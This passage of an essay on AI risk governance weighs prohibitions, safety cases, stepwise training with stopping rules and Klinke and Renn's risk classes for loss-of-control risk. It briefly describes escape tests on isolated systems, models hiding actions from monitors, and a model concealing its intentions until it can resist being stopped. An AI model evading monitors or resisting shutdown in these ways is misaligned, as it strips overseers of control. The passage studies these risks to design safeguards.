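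### Prohibition and "zero appetite"

A company that declares "zero appetite" may mean that the probability of a harm must be zero, or that it will not carry out a particular activity. A developer that declares zero appetite for loss of control in the first sense and keeps training powerful models is in breach from the first day, since the probability is never exactly zero. Its staff will soon learn to ignore the statement. If it instead forbids models to run experiments without a person's approval, staff can follow the rule and an auditor can check the logs.

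The case for a prohibition resembles Gardiner's case for maximin. A prohibition requires no estimates, so there is no panel to choose and no average to dispute. It can also start on a known date. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, thinks a known start date matters for agreements between companies or countries, because a developer that accepts a burdensome restriction today shows that it is serious, whereas rivals may doubt a promise to stop once things become dangerous.

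Westover suggests several temporary rules for American companies. One would bar them from using any AI model for AI research until it is six months old. Another would bar them from ever using models made after January 2026 for AI research. A third would cap the computing power they spend on AI research, perhaps at 10% of the level at the end of 2026. None of these rules requires anyone to judge how dangerous a particular model is.

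But a prohibition can be very expensive if the danger is small. If the true risk in the invented case is 1 in a million, the developer gives up $20 billion of benefits to avoid an expected loss of $10 million. A narrow ban can be too weak, because people can work around it. A developer barred from using recent models for "AI research" could decide that much of its work is ordinary software engineering. Westover also warns that waiting for safety cases might delay a country long enough for an adversary to build powerful AI first. A ban could have the same effect, which is presumably one reason he wants an international one.

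### Making the developer prove its case

A safety case shifts the burden of producing evidence to the developer. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* notes that safety-critical industries have long used these structured arguments. The AI developer with the divided panel would have to explain to its reviewers why the expert who says 1 in 100 is wrong, not just point out that another expert says 1 in a million. If it couldn't, it would have to hold the model back. The "cannot rule out" rule for GPT-6 Astra worked in a similar way, but for a capability instead of a probability.

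In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" for this documentation and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. As The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out, the guidelines don't cover the use of models inside the company or their release to the public.

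*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes how the review is meant to work. The training team argues that its alignment work, isolation and monitoring are adequate. Another employee then looks for weaknesses in that argument, assesses the risk separately, and writes a dissent that the team has to answer. A senior research manager, the head of safety and the chief scientist review the result, and any one of them can veto the run. If somebody later finds a problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI starts a prepared plan to pause every affected run. Auditors are supposed to get enough access to check the claims.

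Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected to safety cases long before anyone proposed them for AI. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argued that people asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She would rather ask them to show how it could be unsafe. She also found little evidence that safety cases work better than other methods, and wanted engineers to design for safety from the start instead of arguing afterwards that the system is safe.

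One of her examples was the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. The aircraft had a safety case, but a public inquiry found that the people who prepared it had missed serious dangers, partly because they assumed that an aircraft with some 30 years of service must already be safe.

OpenAI's dissent report partly answers Leveson, because someone has the job of proving the team wrong. But the dissenter works for the same company and starts from an argument colleagues have already written. The reviewers might also find it easier to ask for a better document than to cancel an expensive run.

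Westover's objection is more basic: nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Auditors would therefore have to rely on loose judgements while companies pressed them to approve. He expects many models to be approved without becoming any safer. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi is more positive about OpenAI's guidelines, which he thinks would be a great improvement if fully adopted. But he doubts that meeting every item would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, and he worries about relying on lists.

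If Westover is right about the theory, an honest reviewer would reject every case for such a model, and the burden of proof would amount to a ban. That burden protects people only if reviewers are willing to keep saying no for a long time.

### Small steps and rules for stopping

The developer could take a small step, look at the results and then decide on the next one, having written down beforehand what would make it stop. In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it used smaller runs to study how models behaved and whether its safeguards worked. It has since had teams of its strongest models try to escape from its isolated research systems. These tests can reveal gaps before there is a model that is even better at finding them.

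This approach requires less knowledge at the start because each step provides more. The panel's estimates might narrow after the experts watch a slightly stronger model for a month. OpenAI's training guidelines also include this kind of stopping rule. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the training run pauses automatically, so no manager has to decide whether the alert justifies the delay.

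However, the developer can't wait for a catastrophe before stopping. By the 3/*n* rule, it would need about 30,000 steps without a catastrophe to show that the risk was below 1 in 10,000 per step. Its stopping rules therefore have to use earlier signs, such as a model reaching the internet or hiding an action from the monitors. The risk also adds up across steps. Ten steps a year at 1 in 10,000 each carry a total risk of about 1 in 1,000, so the developer could allow only about 1 in 100,000 per step to stay within its yearly limit.

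Stopping takes time as well. Westover compares waiting for danger with driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is may go over it if the brakes are weaker than expected. Suppose the risk doubles every month as models improve, and the developer takes two months to notice a warning sign and halt the work. By then the risk will be four times as high. To keep the risk from exceeding 1 in 10,000, the developer has to choose a warning sign that appears when the risk is 1 in 40,000. If it isn't sure it can stop within two months, it needs a larger safety margin.

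Stepwise limits work best for dangers that become visible early and leave people time to react, and nobody can be sure that loss of control would meet either condition. A model that can hide its intentions might behave well at every step until it was able to resist being stopped. Some steps, such as publishing a model's weights, also can't be small, because nobody can take the weights back, however cautiously the developer trained the model.

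### Matching the limit to the uncertainty

The risk researchers Andreas Klinke and Ortwin Renn proposed in 2002 that regulators choose a strategy based on what makes a risk hard to handle. Their scheme overlaps with the earlier table of measurable and mitigable risks but also covers disputes about values.

| What makes the risk hard to handle | Strategy | A possible AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Many causes interact, but experts can estimate the probability and damage reasonably well | Risk-based: estimate the risk and set numerical limits | Ransomware attacks on small firms |
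| Nobody knows the probability or the extent of the damage well | Precaution-based: contain the activity, watch it closely and keep the ability to reverse it | Loss of control |
| People disagree about what the harm means or whether it is worth accepting | Discourse-based: bring the people affected into the decision | How much risk the public should bear for faster medical research |

Klinke and Renn sort risks into classes named after figures from Greek myth. A large dam belongs to the Damocles class because a collapse is very unlikely but would be terrible, and they recommend a risk-based strategy for it. The Pythia class contains risks whose probability and damage are both uncertain, and these call for precaution. Loss of control fits the Pythia class, but it also raises the kind of disagreement that Klinke and Renn would send to public discussion, so a developer can't simply choose the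 strategy for one class.

Somebody still has to classify each risk, and a developer would often prefer a numerical limit that it can meet by adjusting its calculations. The pooling example suggests a test that is harder to manipulate. If every reasonable way of combining the estimates leads to the same conclusion, the estimates are probably good enough to use. If the conclusion depends on the method, as it did for the invented panel, the developer should treat the risk as one that calls for precaution.

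The developer could then combine several forms of limit. It might ban the release of the model's weights, and train the model in small, isolated steps with paired indicators that trigger a stop. It could require a safety case before giving the model internet access or using it for AI research. The 1 in 10,000 figure would still help show how strict these rules have to be. For example, if a credible expert puts the risk at 1 in 100, safeguards that remove 90% of it would leave a risk of 1 in 1,000, ten times the developer's limit.
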